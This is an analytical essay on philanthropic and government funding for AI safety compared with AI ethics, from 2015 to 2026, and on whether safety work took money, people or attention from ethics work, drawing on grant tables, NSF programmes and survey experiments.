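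By 2026 the two camps' largest grants were no longer on the same scale. One year of Redwood's new funding is more than four times the total that Humanity AI's first 12 named recipients received. Epoch's renewal is more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four years. Other safety groups have grown similarly. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). By comparison, DAIR opened with $3.7 million. Open Philanthropy paid for most of the Georgetown centre, which is among FAR.AI's supporters, so adding the centre's funding to FAR.AI's may count some dollars twice.

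#### Typical grants

Up to 2023, the average AI safety grant was $1.67 million at Open Philanthropy and $274,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The medians were much lower, about $257,000 and $100,000, because a few very large grants raised the averages. No funder or researcher has published a median for ethics grants, but the median of the nine in the table is $570,000, more than twice Open Philanthropy's median for safety grants.

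That does not mean ethics grants are typically bigger. The nine grants went to some of the best-known organisations in the ethics camp, while Open Philanthropy's list includes small awards to individual researchers. Medians can also change a lot as more grants are counted. The 2023 edition of McAleese's overview put the Survival and Flourishing Fund's median grant at $216,000, and a later edition, which included more of that year's grants, put it at less than half that. Still, a safety researcher applying for a first grant in those years could expect a sum much closer to $100,000 than to the millions reported in headlines.

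#### What a dollar buys

Money is also a poor measure of how many people each camp employs, and the safety camp's lead in researchers is probably smaller than its lead in dollars. McAleese calculated from tax returns that Redwood's total expenses were 3.3 times its wage bill and MIRI's were 1.6 times. If Redwood's ratio still holds, $35 million a year would include about $10.6 million in wages. Laboratories that experiment on AI models have to pay for computing, and Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for top researchers. An institute that interviews warehouse workers or reads procurement contracts has no comparable computing bill.

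### Counting the companies

McAleese also estimated what DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a much smaller start-up, spent on their own safety research in 2023. He guessed the size of each safety team, multiplied it by a typical salary and roughly doubled the result to cover overheads. The total was $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. For Anthropic, which then had 164 employees, he assumed 10 to 40 safety researchers at $600,000 each. Doubling his salary figure of $360,000 would have given $720,000, so his estimate for Anthropic may be low by his own method. He also thought the total was conservative because it probably understated the companies' computing costs.

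The three main charitable sources, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, gave about $80 million for safety in 2023. Including the companies' safety spending raises that total by 40%. The companies have grown so much since then that the 2023 estimate can't be used to judge spending in 2026.

What counts as safety work inside a company is also debatable. McAleese credits OpenAI with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models less likely to produce harmful text, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, so a strict count might include only part of its cost.

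A comparison that counts company spending on safety should also count company spending on ethics. Google had an Ethical AI team, which Gebru co-led, and other technology companies have paid staff to work on bias and fairness. McAleese had no reason to count this work, since his subject was safety, but using his company figures without adding any for ethics will exaggerate the difference. Until someone estimates spending on the ethics teams, it is fairer to leave companies out of both totals.

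### The sums by period

The safety column below gives the lowest and highest yearly estimates in each period, excluding companies' in-house research. The ethics totals are blank because no such totals exist. The last column shows the largest ethics sum on record for each period, as a rough guide.

| Period | Safety, per year | Ethics, per year | Largest documented ethics sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | $9 million (2017) to $40 million (2019) | | $26 million for the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, spent over about five years |
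| 2020–2022 | $10–50 million (2020) to $105–117 million (2022) | | $3.7 million raised by DAIR |
| 2023–2024 | $80 million (2023) to $216 million (2024) | | $200 million pledged by ten foundations, with no timetable |
| 2025–2026 | $380 million (2025) to over $1 billion (2026, projected) | | $500 million pledged by Humanity AI over five years |

McAleese took the safety estimates for the first period from the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours. These estimates are too low if one counts commitments in full. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, more than three times the estimated total for the whole field. Its $55 million grant to Georgetown in 2019 also exceeded that year's estimate of $40 million. The estimators must have spread these grants over several years or left them out.

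The 2022 range is the sum of McAleese's figures for Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and FTX, which left some of its grants unpaid. The 2025 figure combines Coefficient Giving's commitments with about $29 million recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Including smaller funders would add roughly $100 million, some of it counted twice.

It is impossible to say which camp had more money in 2017. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative provided about $5 million a year, and Luminate, MacArthur and others made their own grants. Safety had $9 million, or much more if the OpenAI grant is counted. The two totals were probably similar, and which was larger depends on the definitions used.

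The gap seems to have opened after 2020. A MacArthur programme manager told the European AI & Society Fund in 2023 that American foundations had made one big push into AI and society around 2017 and another during the racial justice protests of 2020, with little movement since. The manager also thought the trend towards funding work on bias was already receding. This is one person's view, and it came before the $200 million pledge, but it is consistent with the growth in safety commitments, which more than doubled between 2019 and 2022 even on the low estimates.

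By 2025, the choice of method no longer changes which field received more money. Even if Humanity AI's members pay their pledge evenly, at $100 million a year, and every dollar goes to ethics, safety's $380 million is almost four times as much. To close the gap, ethics funders would have needed to give another $280 million outside the coalition, and counting all of McGovern's grants as ethics would supply only about a quarter of that. In 2026 the ratio reaches ten to one if Coefficient Giving meets its projection. Spreading that year's commitments over three years reduces them to about $333 million a year, which is still more than three times the pledge. These figures support "several times as much", but the ten-to-one ratio compares a projection of multi-year commitments with one year of a pledge.

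## Did safety money take funds and people from ethics work?

Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League thinks AI safety grew partly at the expense of people working on harms that AI already causes. In October 2023 she wrote that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Her point about resources is a claim of crowding out, which can't be established just by showing that safety has more money.

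Crowding out is the difference between what ethics groups received and what they would have received without the safety donors. Suppose each camp starts with $50 million a year, and five years later ethics has $60 million and safety has $300 million. The gap is now large, but ethics may have lost nothing. If ethics would have reached $80 million on its own, it lost $20 million a year even though its income rose, and 8 cents of every new safety dollar came out of ethics. Nobody can observe the $80 million, so the argument depends on four premises:

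1. Donors have a fixed sum for AI, so a dollar for safety is a dollar less for ethics.
2. The donors who paid for safety would otherwise have paid for ethics.
3. Staff and students follow the money.
4. Nobody else made good the loss.

Ethics groups could lose people to safety work without losing money, because donors who would never have funded an ethics group can still pay for safety jobs that attract its computer scientists.

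### Where the safety donors' money would have gone

Ford and MacArthur have roughly fixed budgets, because they spend a fairly steady share of an endowment and divide it among programmes. Coefficient Giving, the main safety donor, has no fixed AI budget and expects its AI commitments in 2026 to be about six times those of 2024.

Outside AI, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's staff at Open Philanthropy funded causes such as malaria, pandemics and farm animals, and Holden Karnofsky had given job losses and inequality a lower priority in 2016. Open Philanthropy's criminal justice reform programme was the most plausible source of money for an ethics group, since it could have paid for a study of the risk scores that courts use. That programme had its own budget, so the growth of the AI programme did not obviously reduce its funding.

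Jaan Tallinn's giving outside AI has gone to work on subjects such as nuclear war and biosecurity. The fairness track in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round directed about 12% of the money, and any ethics group that benefited did so because a safety donor had set up the fund. Sam Bankman-Fried gave to effective altruist causes, so if FTX's Future Fund had ignored AI, it would probably have given more to pandemic prevention, which it also supported.

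Stated aims are imperfect evidence, since donors change their minds and may think too well of their own motives. Still, none of the three seems to have been a likely funder of a group like DAIR. If safety crowded out anything in their giving, it was probably work on global health and biosecurity.

The next generation of donors may be different. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who become rich when their companies go public will often want to do something about AI, and many won't yet have decided which harms matter most. Crowding out is much more likely with a new donor who would have listened to either camp but hears from only one than it was with Moskovitz or Tallinn.

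### Ford and MacArthur after spring 2023

Safety's rise could also have hurt ethics groups by changing their own funders' minds. Public alarm about extinction rose sharply in spring 2023, between the Future of Life Institute's open letter on 22 March and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk on 30 May. The heads of leading AI companies signed the statement. Later that year Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and places himself closer to the safety camp, looked at what Ford and MacArthur had given three ethics groups before and after that spring. He found no sign that the groups were having a harder time raising money.

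The table adds up the commitments he listed for 2021 and 2023.

| Recipient | Ford and MacArthur, 2021 | Ford and MacArthur, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 | $1.83 million |
| AI for the People | $500,000 | $350,000 |
| DAIR | $2 million | $1.10 million |
| Total | $3.07 million | $3.28 million |

This result is weaker than Grunewald's summary suggests. The total rose by 7%, while US consumer prices rose by about 12%. Two of the three groups received less, and the whole increase went to the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's own organisation. But the later grants covered shorter periods. The 2023 grants came to about $1.42 million a year, compared with about $1.05 million for the 2021 grants, excluding one of unknown length. If that grant covered a single year, the 2021 figure rises to about $1.35 million, still slightly lower.

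Only Ford's two grants of August 2023, worth $2.43 million, definitely came after the alarm. Grunewald couldn't date MacArthur's two grants. He also noted that foundations can take months to approve a grant, so August may have been too early for a change of mind to show. He looked at some of the best-known ethics groups, but a foundation that was losing interest would probably drop obscure ones first. He concluded only that the worst and fastest version of crowding out had not happened.

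Later records don't show a retreat either. MacArthur supported DAIR again in 2025, as did Humanity AI, a pool that includes both foundations, and the ethics funders' pledges grew between 2023 and 2025. The members may have given some of the pledged money anyway, and a full yearly series isn't possible because Ford's online database has gaps.

If ethics giving did falter, safety may not have been the reason. Enthusiasm that depended on the racial justice protests of 2020 could have faded even without any open letter about extinction. A MacArthur manager already saw it receding in 2023.

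### Two programmes at the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds basic research, is a better test because the same part of it has funded both ethics and safety work. Each time, a private partner paid some of the cost.

NSF and Amazon announced the Fairness in AI programme in 2019. Henry Kautz, an NSF official, said each planned to provide about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The money funded computer science projects on topics such as detecting bias and making automated decisions easier to explain. NSF put the 2022 awards, the last of three planned rounds, at up to $9.5 million.

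NSF's safety programme came next. Its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered $20 million over two years for research on making machine learning systems safe in conditions that ordinary tests don't cover. Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of this. The first awards came to $10.9 million, according to NSF.

| | Fairness in AI | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems |
|---|---|---|
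| Private partner | Amazon | Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Planned total | About $20 million over three rounds | $20 million over two rounds |
| Partner's share | About half | A quarter |
| Public money per private dollar | About $1 | $3 |
| Size of an award | $600,000 to $1 million (2021 call) | Up to $1.5 million |
| What the partner saw | Summary statistics | Full proposals and unsigned reviews |
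| Who chose the winners | NSF | NSF |

#### Who steered whom

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Amazon chose the winning proposals. Open Philanthropy could watch the review and read the award-holders' reports, whereas Amazon, according to NSF's 2021 call, learned little more than the number of proposals and the reviewers' ratings. Amazon's opportunity to influence projects came after the selection. VentureBeat's *Will Amazon's cosponsored NSF solicitation help or warp AI research* reported researchers' worries that the company might pay its share under a contract, after reviewing the budget and negotiating terms. NSF replied to such criticism that Amazon's staff could advise a project only if the award-holder agreed, according to AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019).

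Partners can also influence which subjects get a programme, and the evidence that they did so is stronger for safety. *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, a notice on a website for safety researchers, reported a year of negotiation and called Open Philanthropy's support "essential to creating this opportunity". The writer was a grateful ally and may have exaggerated, but the contents of the call for proposals also suggest that Open Philanthropy influenced it. The call invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of AI models, a favourite subject of the safety camp. It warned of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the worry that Karnofsky described in 2016. It also excluded projects that would make systems safer only by making them more accurate, so that the money would not simply pay for more capable AI. Open Philanthropy contributed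 $5 million and helped to create a $20 million federal programme on a subject it cared about.

Fairness was on NSF's agenda before Amazon became involved. Kautz said the agency had funded such research "for some time", and the government's 2019 strategy for AI research already included ethical and legal questions. Amazon's contribution roughly doubled the programme's budget but probably had less influence on its subject. Yochai Benkler, a co-director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected to the arrangement. He wanted governments to pay for this research instead of hoping that industry would "fill the gap without corrupting the process", as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019). Part of his objection also applies to Open Philanthropy, which had no product to sell but did have a view about which risks mattered most.

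#### Whether fairness research paid for it

Steering research towards safety does not necessarily take money from ethics work. Fairness researchers lost money only if NSF took its $15 million share of the safety programme from them. NSF had planned three rounds of fairness awards from the start and completed all three, so the fact that the last awards came in 2022, shortly before the safety call in February 2023, does not show that it moved the money. The safety call was also not a reaction to the alarm about AI that spring, since it appeared more than three weeks before the open letter on pausing AI, and the negotiations must have begun about a year before the call.

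NSF's share of the safety programme was also small, at $7.5 million a year, or less than 1% of the roughly $1 billion it was spending annually on computer science. If the money came evenly from the whole computer science budget, and fairness research made up a fiftieth of that budget, fairness research lost about $150,000 a year. In May 2023 the government announced $140 million for seven new AI institutes, whose subjects included ethical and trustworthy AI as well as climate change and cybersecurity, according to NSF.

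Ethics funders later made a similar arrangement with the agency. Ford, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment were NSF's partners in ReDDDoT, a responsible technology programme that awarded more than $18 million to 44 teams, according to NSF. Data & Society and the Mozilla Foundation were among the winners. Not all of the money was for AI, and only 24 of the 44 project titles mention it. Congress had already told NSF to support this kind of work, so the foundations were encouraging something the agency had to do anyway.

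Comparing the programmes in NSF's award database understates the funding for fairness. The budgets listed for fairness awards leave out Amazon's share, which was about half, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. The budgets listed for safety awards probably include Open Philanthropy's money, because it went through NSF.

### Researchers and students

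Nobody appears to have traced whether individual researchers left ethics for safety, so the evidence about people is indirect. Safety work can pay more. The salary that Stephen McAleese assumed for one safety researcher at an AI company was more than three times what Ford's 2021 grant gave the Algorithmic Justice League each year. Safety funders have also made their field easier to enter, through fellowships such as MATS and small grants for people who want to retrain.

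However, the two camps recruit only some of the same people. Ethics groups employ sociologists, lawyers and campaigners, most of whom would have little use for a fellowship in machine learning. The camps compete mainly for computer scientists who could do either kind of work. NSF's fairness programme also needed these computer scientists, because it required one to lead every project.

MATS rejects the great majority of its applicants. Safety work therefore seems to have had more willing people than places, and those MATS rejected could still join an ethics group. But the programme presumably kept the applicants it thought ablest, and losing even one such person would matter to an institute with a handful of researchers.

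Public money weakens the argument further, since it trains many researchers who don't depend on either camp's donors. In 2022 Britain's research funding agency announced £117 million for doctoral training in AI, enough for at least 500 students, with responsible and trustworthy AI among the priorities. NSF's graduate fellowships support about 2,000 new students a year across the sciences. A student with public funding is freer to choose between studying bias and studying loss of control than someone on a fellowship from one camp.

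It is also unclear what counts as losing someone to safety work. Some of the researchers Roytburg and Miller labelled "mixed" may have alternated between the two subjects or worked on both at once. A computer scientist who studies bias one year and robustness the next has not left ethics work in the way that a DAIR researcher who joins OpenAI has.

### Ethics teams inside companies

The clearest losses of ethics jobs were inside technology companies. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. In November, about a week after Elon Musk bought it, Twitter dismissed roughly half its staff, including nearly all of a team that studied bias in its algorithms. Microsoft had cut its ethics and society team to seven people by that autumn and closed it in March 2023, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI.

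Alarm about AI safety does not explain these cuts. All three companies made them before the open letter appeared, when the industry was cutting tens of thousands of jobs. Musk is a harder case because he was also an early safety donor. But he dismissed engineers, salespeople and content moderators along with the ethics researchers, which looks much more like cost-cutting than a transfer from ethics to safety.

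Companies have not reliably supported safety teams either. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling systems smarter than people and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024.

The cuts may still have made foundation money scarcer for each ethics group. When a company pushes out its ethics researchers, some of them start nonprofits. Gebru founded DAIR, and Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, co-founded Humane Intelligence. New groups like these often apply to the same few foundations. A director who finds it harder to win a grant might blame the safety camp when the actual cause is that more groups are applying.

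### Whether alarm helped both camps

Alarm about AI may instead have increased giving to both camps. The ten foundations announced their $200 million pledge on 1 November 2023, the day the British government opened an international summit that dealt largely with catastrophic risks. If donors had been moving from ethics to safety, ethics groups should have been losing funding around then, yet their funders made the largest pledge the field had seen. A programme officer seeking money for a project on biased hiring software probably has an easier time when the trustees have been reading about AI all year, even if the articles were about extinction.

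It is hard to prove that warnings about extinction affected ethics funding, because safety commitments and ethics pledges may both have grown in response to ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the open letter, and it led foundations that had previously ignored AI to consider it. If ChatGPT caused both increases, the warnings neither helped nor hurt ethics groups. ChatGPT and the warnings came too close together for a few grants to separate their effects.

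The totals limit how much money safety could have taken from ethics. Safety giving rose from about $80 million in 2023 to $380 million in 2025. Suppose all of Humanity AI's pledge, about $100 million a year, goes to ethics, and that the pledge would have been twice as large without the safety donors. Ethics would then have lost $100 million a year, a third of the increase in safety money. Even then, most of safety's new money must have come from somewhere else, and a smaller loss would fit the evidence just as well.

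### The federal cuts of 2025

In 2025 the US government openly cut funding for ethics research. On 18 April NSF published new priorities, and it terminated grants that no longer fitted them, including those on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. According to NSF's *Updates on priorities* (2025), the agency would not consider appeals. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) put the first wave at about 430 grants worth some $328 million.

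Several of the cancelled grants were for work on AI's present harms. One computer scientist had been studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others were helping people detect deepfakes, according to IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for research on AI literacy more than a year before it was due to end. She told Zimmer and Miller (2025) that she had thought this grant was "totally safe". NSF gave her no explanation, but she suspected that the word "misinformation" in the project's summary was the reason.

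More than half of the first 1,500 or so grants the NSF terminated were meant to bring women, ethnic minorities and other underrepresented groups into science, according to Chicago State University's *NSF’s grant cuts fall heaviest on scientists from underrepresented groups*. AI ethics was not the main target, but the cuts could still affect the field later, because they will probably leave fewer scientists from the communities whose treatment by AI systems it studies.

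In June a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate some awards. Three months later a different judge declined to block the termination of more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion (Lakhani 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation*). Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* counted more than 3,800 terminated or frozen grants across NSF and the National Institutes of Health, with about $3 billion unspent.

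No one has published a figure for AI ethics alone. But if 5% of the $328 million lost in the April wave was for AI ethics, researchers in that field lost $16.4 million in a few days. That is more than they would have lost if all the public money in the safety programme, NSF's $15 million, had been taken from ethics work.

The cuts also make it less likely that public money would make up for any loss that safety donors did cause. NSF still invites foundations to become partners, and on the day it issued its new priorities it posted a second ReDDDoT call, for $12 million, according to HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* (2025). NSF has since archived the programme's page, NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies*. It has also archived the older fairness and safety calls, so the page's archived status doesn't show whether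 NSF made the second round of awards.

AI remained one of the agency's priorities. NSF later announced $100 million for AI institutes, which it said would partly support an executive order calling for wider AI literacy, the subject of the grant Fiesler had lost.

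## Did it take attention?

Joy Buolamwini's complaint of October 2023 was about legislative attention as well as money. Attention often shifts before funding does, because trustees read about a danger before voting to fund work on it. Students and legislators likewise hear of a problem before writing a thesis or a bill about it. If alarm about extinction drew attention away from biased software in 2023, ethics groups could lose grants, recruits and laws several years later.

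### The finite-attention argument

Most of the critics who called extinction a distraction in 2023 did not explain how it distracted people. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gave the fullest explanation, in reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement that preventing extinction should be "a global priority". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers wrote it for the magazine *Noema*. Three of the four were at Canadian universities and one was a vice-president at Google.

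Richards and colleagues argue that attention is scarce. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so their attention tends to gather on a few subjects. Extinction has an advantage over other subjects because it is so bad. Anyone who treats the loss as infinite and gives it any probability above zero will rank it above every other problem. They conclude that making extinction a global priority would divert attention and resources from privacy, biased decisions and the effect of AI on workers. They think work on present problems, such as manipulation by chatbots, does not take away from preventing extinction in the same way, because it also makes a later catastrophe less likely.

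Richards and colleagues also described rules that could conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models makes sense if you fear a system escaping human control, but it could make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. This objection is stronger than the one about attention because it would hold even if legislators had unlimited time. Richards and colleagues did not want research on existential risk to stop, and they conceded that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety.

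Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*) that extinction makes headlines, so people repeat the claim and come to give it more weight than the evidence supports. They add that many of the loudest warnings come from technology leaders, who have a financial interest in AI. They also note that the philosopher William MacAskill concedes that concern for the far future can direct resources away from the global poor. His concession is about poverty, however, and is little evidence about AI ethics.

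As evidence that present harms worry people, Jecker and colleagues cite a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58% said AI tools could entrench bias in data. The poll was about the use of AI in science, so it is a poor test of distraction, but it suggests that scientists still worried about bias after months of headlines about extinction. Jecker and colleagues end by recommending a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, which would be impossible if attention to one always came at the expense of the other.

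### One store of attention or two

Both articles assume, without defending it at length, that concern about one AI risk competes with concern about another for the same limited attention. Suppose a newspaper prints 20 stories about AI in one year, 16 on present harms and 4 on extinction, and 60 the next year, split evenly. The share on present harms falls from 80% to 50%, but the number nearly doubles, and the extra stories replace sport or foreign news.

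Whether the ethics camp has lost anything in this example depends on whether it needs a share of attention or an amount. The amount matters for public awareness, but the share matters when the number of places is fixed, as on a summit agenda. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

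Legislation falls somewhere in between, since the number of bills grew quickly but legislatures still had time to pass only a few. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports that US states introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, and enacted 14. Many of the new laws covered subjects close to the ethics camp's concerns, such as police use of AI, profiling and faked political advertisements.

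In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) rejected the premise that attention comes from a single store. They pointed out that California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed bias and job losses. They concluded that the distraction argument was "largely unsupported", but accepted that there are some trade-offs. For example, regulators worried about bias might work on cleaning training data, which would do little against loss of control. One of the seven philosophers and social scientists who wrote the article works for the Future of Life Institute, and part of their evidence comes from Grunewald, who also leans towards the safety camp.

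### A test with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the premise on the public. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

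Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines, each group on a different topic: the existential risks of AI, its immediate risks, or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated statements about each kind of outcome. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing it. They came to suspect that this question mixed up two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions. The table shows how much reading about existential risk changed the average rating.

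| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | | | +0.31* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | | | +0.14* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
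| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance at the usual 5% threshold, after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, three or four would pass the threshold by luck even if headlines had no effect.

People who read headlines about existential risk thought AI more capable of causing it. The only result that points towards distraction is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any drop among Americans was probably no bigger than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. However, half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so a small effect in Britain remains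 possible.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd because existential harms could include human extinction. They may have marked each statement as "serious" without comparing them, in which case the ratings are a poor guide to priorities.

The design has other limits as a test of the *Noema* argument. Participants could rate every risk highly, but the argument is about what people do when they have to choose among risks. Hoes and Gilardi also asked for rankings in the first two studies, but their conclusion about distraction rests on the separate ratings. Participants read alone, so the experiment didn't capture how people take cues from one another. And by February 2024 the public had already seen almost a year of headlines about extinction,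 so the experiment measured only the effect of reading five more headlines.

Hoes said in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on a forum popular with safety researchers, went further and treated the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The study is good evidence against a large, immediate effect on public opinion. But it recruited ordinary members of an online survey panel, so it doesn't show whether concern about long-term risks diverts funders' money or legislators' time from present problems.

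### Making people choose

Later studies have come closer to forcing respondents to choose. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each question showed four of 18 messages, and respondents picked the most and least compelling. Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write as members of the safety camp, so the result was unwelcome to them, which makes it more believable.

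Respondents also tended to pick messages about inequality, the theme closest to AI ethics work on discrimination, as the least persuasive. If biased software gets little public attention, warnings about extinction may have little to do with it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks and compared their opinions before and after. Afterward, readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and they blamed developers for harm about as much as before. These results fit the idea that alarm about catastrophic risks does not displace other concerns, but the questions about work asked whether machines would match or replace people, not whether job losses matter.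 Hou and colleagues included this group only to check that a single reading session could change opinions, and they had no control group to compare it with.

Experts also seem to spread their attention widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three AI risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities, the item that sounds closest to the safety camp's main worry, tied for fourth at 21.6%. The top risk received about twice the 12.5% that each would have received if the experts had chosen at random, so no single risk dominated. Discrimination was not in the top five, but one survey can't show whether it would have ranked higher before 2023.

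### Searches and followers

Grunewald used Google data from January 2022 onwards to track searches for four topics, including algorithmic bias and copyright, and for ten people and organisations, most of them in the ethics camp. Interest in 11 of the 14 was higher after the risk of extinction from AI became news in spring 2023 than between the launch of ChatGPT and that spring.

This rise could have come from growing interest in AI generally, so he used a regression to estimate how much searches for each topic changed with searches about existential risk when general interest in AI stayed the same. He measured everything in standard deviations, which reflect how much each series normally varies. An increase of 0.3 standard deviations would lift a topic from its median to about its 62nd percentile.

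| Search topic | Effect of a one-unit rise in interest in existential risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

For the other ten topics, the interval included zero. Grunewald named copyright as the only topic that may have lost attention, and noted that people search for it for many reasons unrelated to AI. His table shows a second such topic, "AI ethics", which is the ethics camp's own name and also has an estimate just below zero.

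Grunewald called the regression weak evidence. It gives the true effect only if nothing else affects both kinds of search, and he thought something probably did. For instance, a congressional hearing at which witnesses discussed both extinction and bias would raise both kinds of search without either causing the other. As a check, he ran the same model on well-known safety figures and found the expected increases for most of them. But the increase for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in *Time* magazine for AI development to be shut down, was only 0.1, a quarter of Bender's. The comparison is rough because the units differ from person to person, but it gives some reason to doubt the model.

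He also counted Twitter followers. Ethics advocates gained them at least as fast during and after the alarm as before it, with sudden jumps for Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan. The jumps may have happened because journalists covering the extinction story wanted critics to quote. If so, the alarm brought these three an audience, though some of the new followers may have wanted to hear them on extinction rather than on biased software.

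Grunewald's figures don't show how much attention extinction received, because his units don't show how popular each search was. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the open letter, the statement on extinction and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. On this evidence, the public never gave extinction enough attention to deprive other subjects of it, and a present harm could still attract attention two years later.

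### Officials and donors

The closest evidence on officials comes from Hatz and colleagues, three of whom have ties to the safety-leaning centre GovAI. They surveyed about 500 local elected officials in the United States in spring 2022 and a similar number in May and June 2023, just as the alarm about extinction peaked. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. This rise can't be credited to the warnings about extinction, because ChatGPT was also released between the surveys. The officials were clearly still thinking about present harms. Across the two surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance, and 52% favoured checking hiring software for bias. Most did not expect to make decisions about AI in the next few years. Members of Congress are a different audience, and donors can reach them more directly than through headlines, by paying for policy staff.

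Nobody seems to have run a comparable study of donors, and the public's answers can't substitute for theirs. Suppose a programme officer with $10 million always funds the problem they rate most important. They rate biased software 8 out of 10 and extinction 5, so all the money goes to work on bias. If a year of headlines then raises extinction to 9 and leaves bias at 8, the ethics groups lose the full $10 million. A survey like Hoes and Gilardi's would still find no distraction, because concern about bias never fell. The officer's trustees might instead double the AI budget and fund both, and the growth in ethics pledges after 2023 suggests that some funders did something like this.

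Foundations hold records that could show which happened more often, including which proposals their staff invited in 2022 and in 2024, which ones they turned down, and what the trustees discussed when they set the budgets. Hoes and Gilardi questioned 10,800 people across their three experiments, but the decisions that matter most to an ethics institute may be made by a few dozen people at about ten foundations.

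## Funders who pay for both kinds of work

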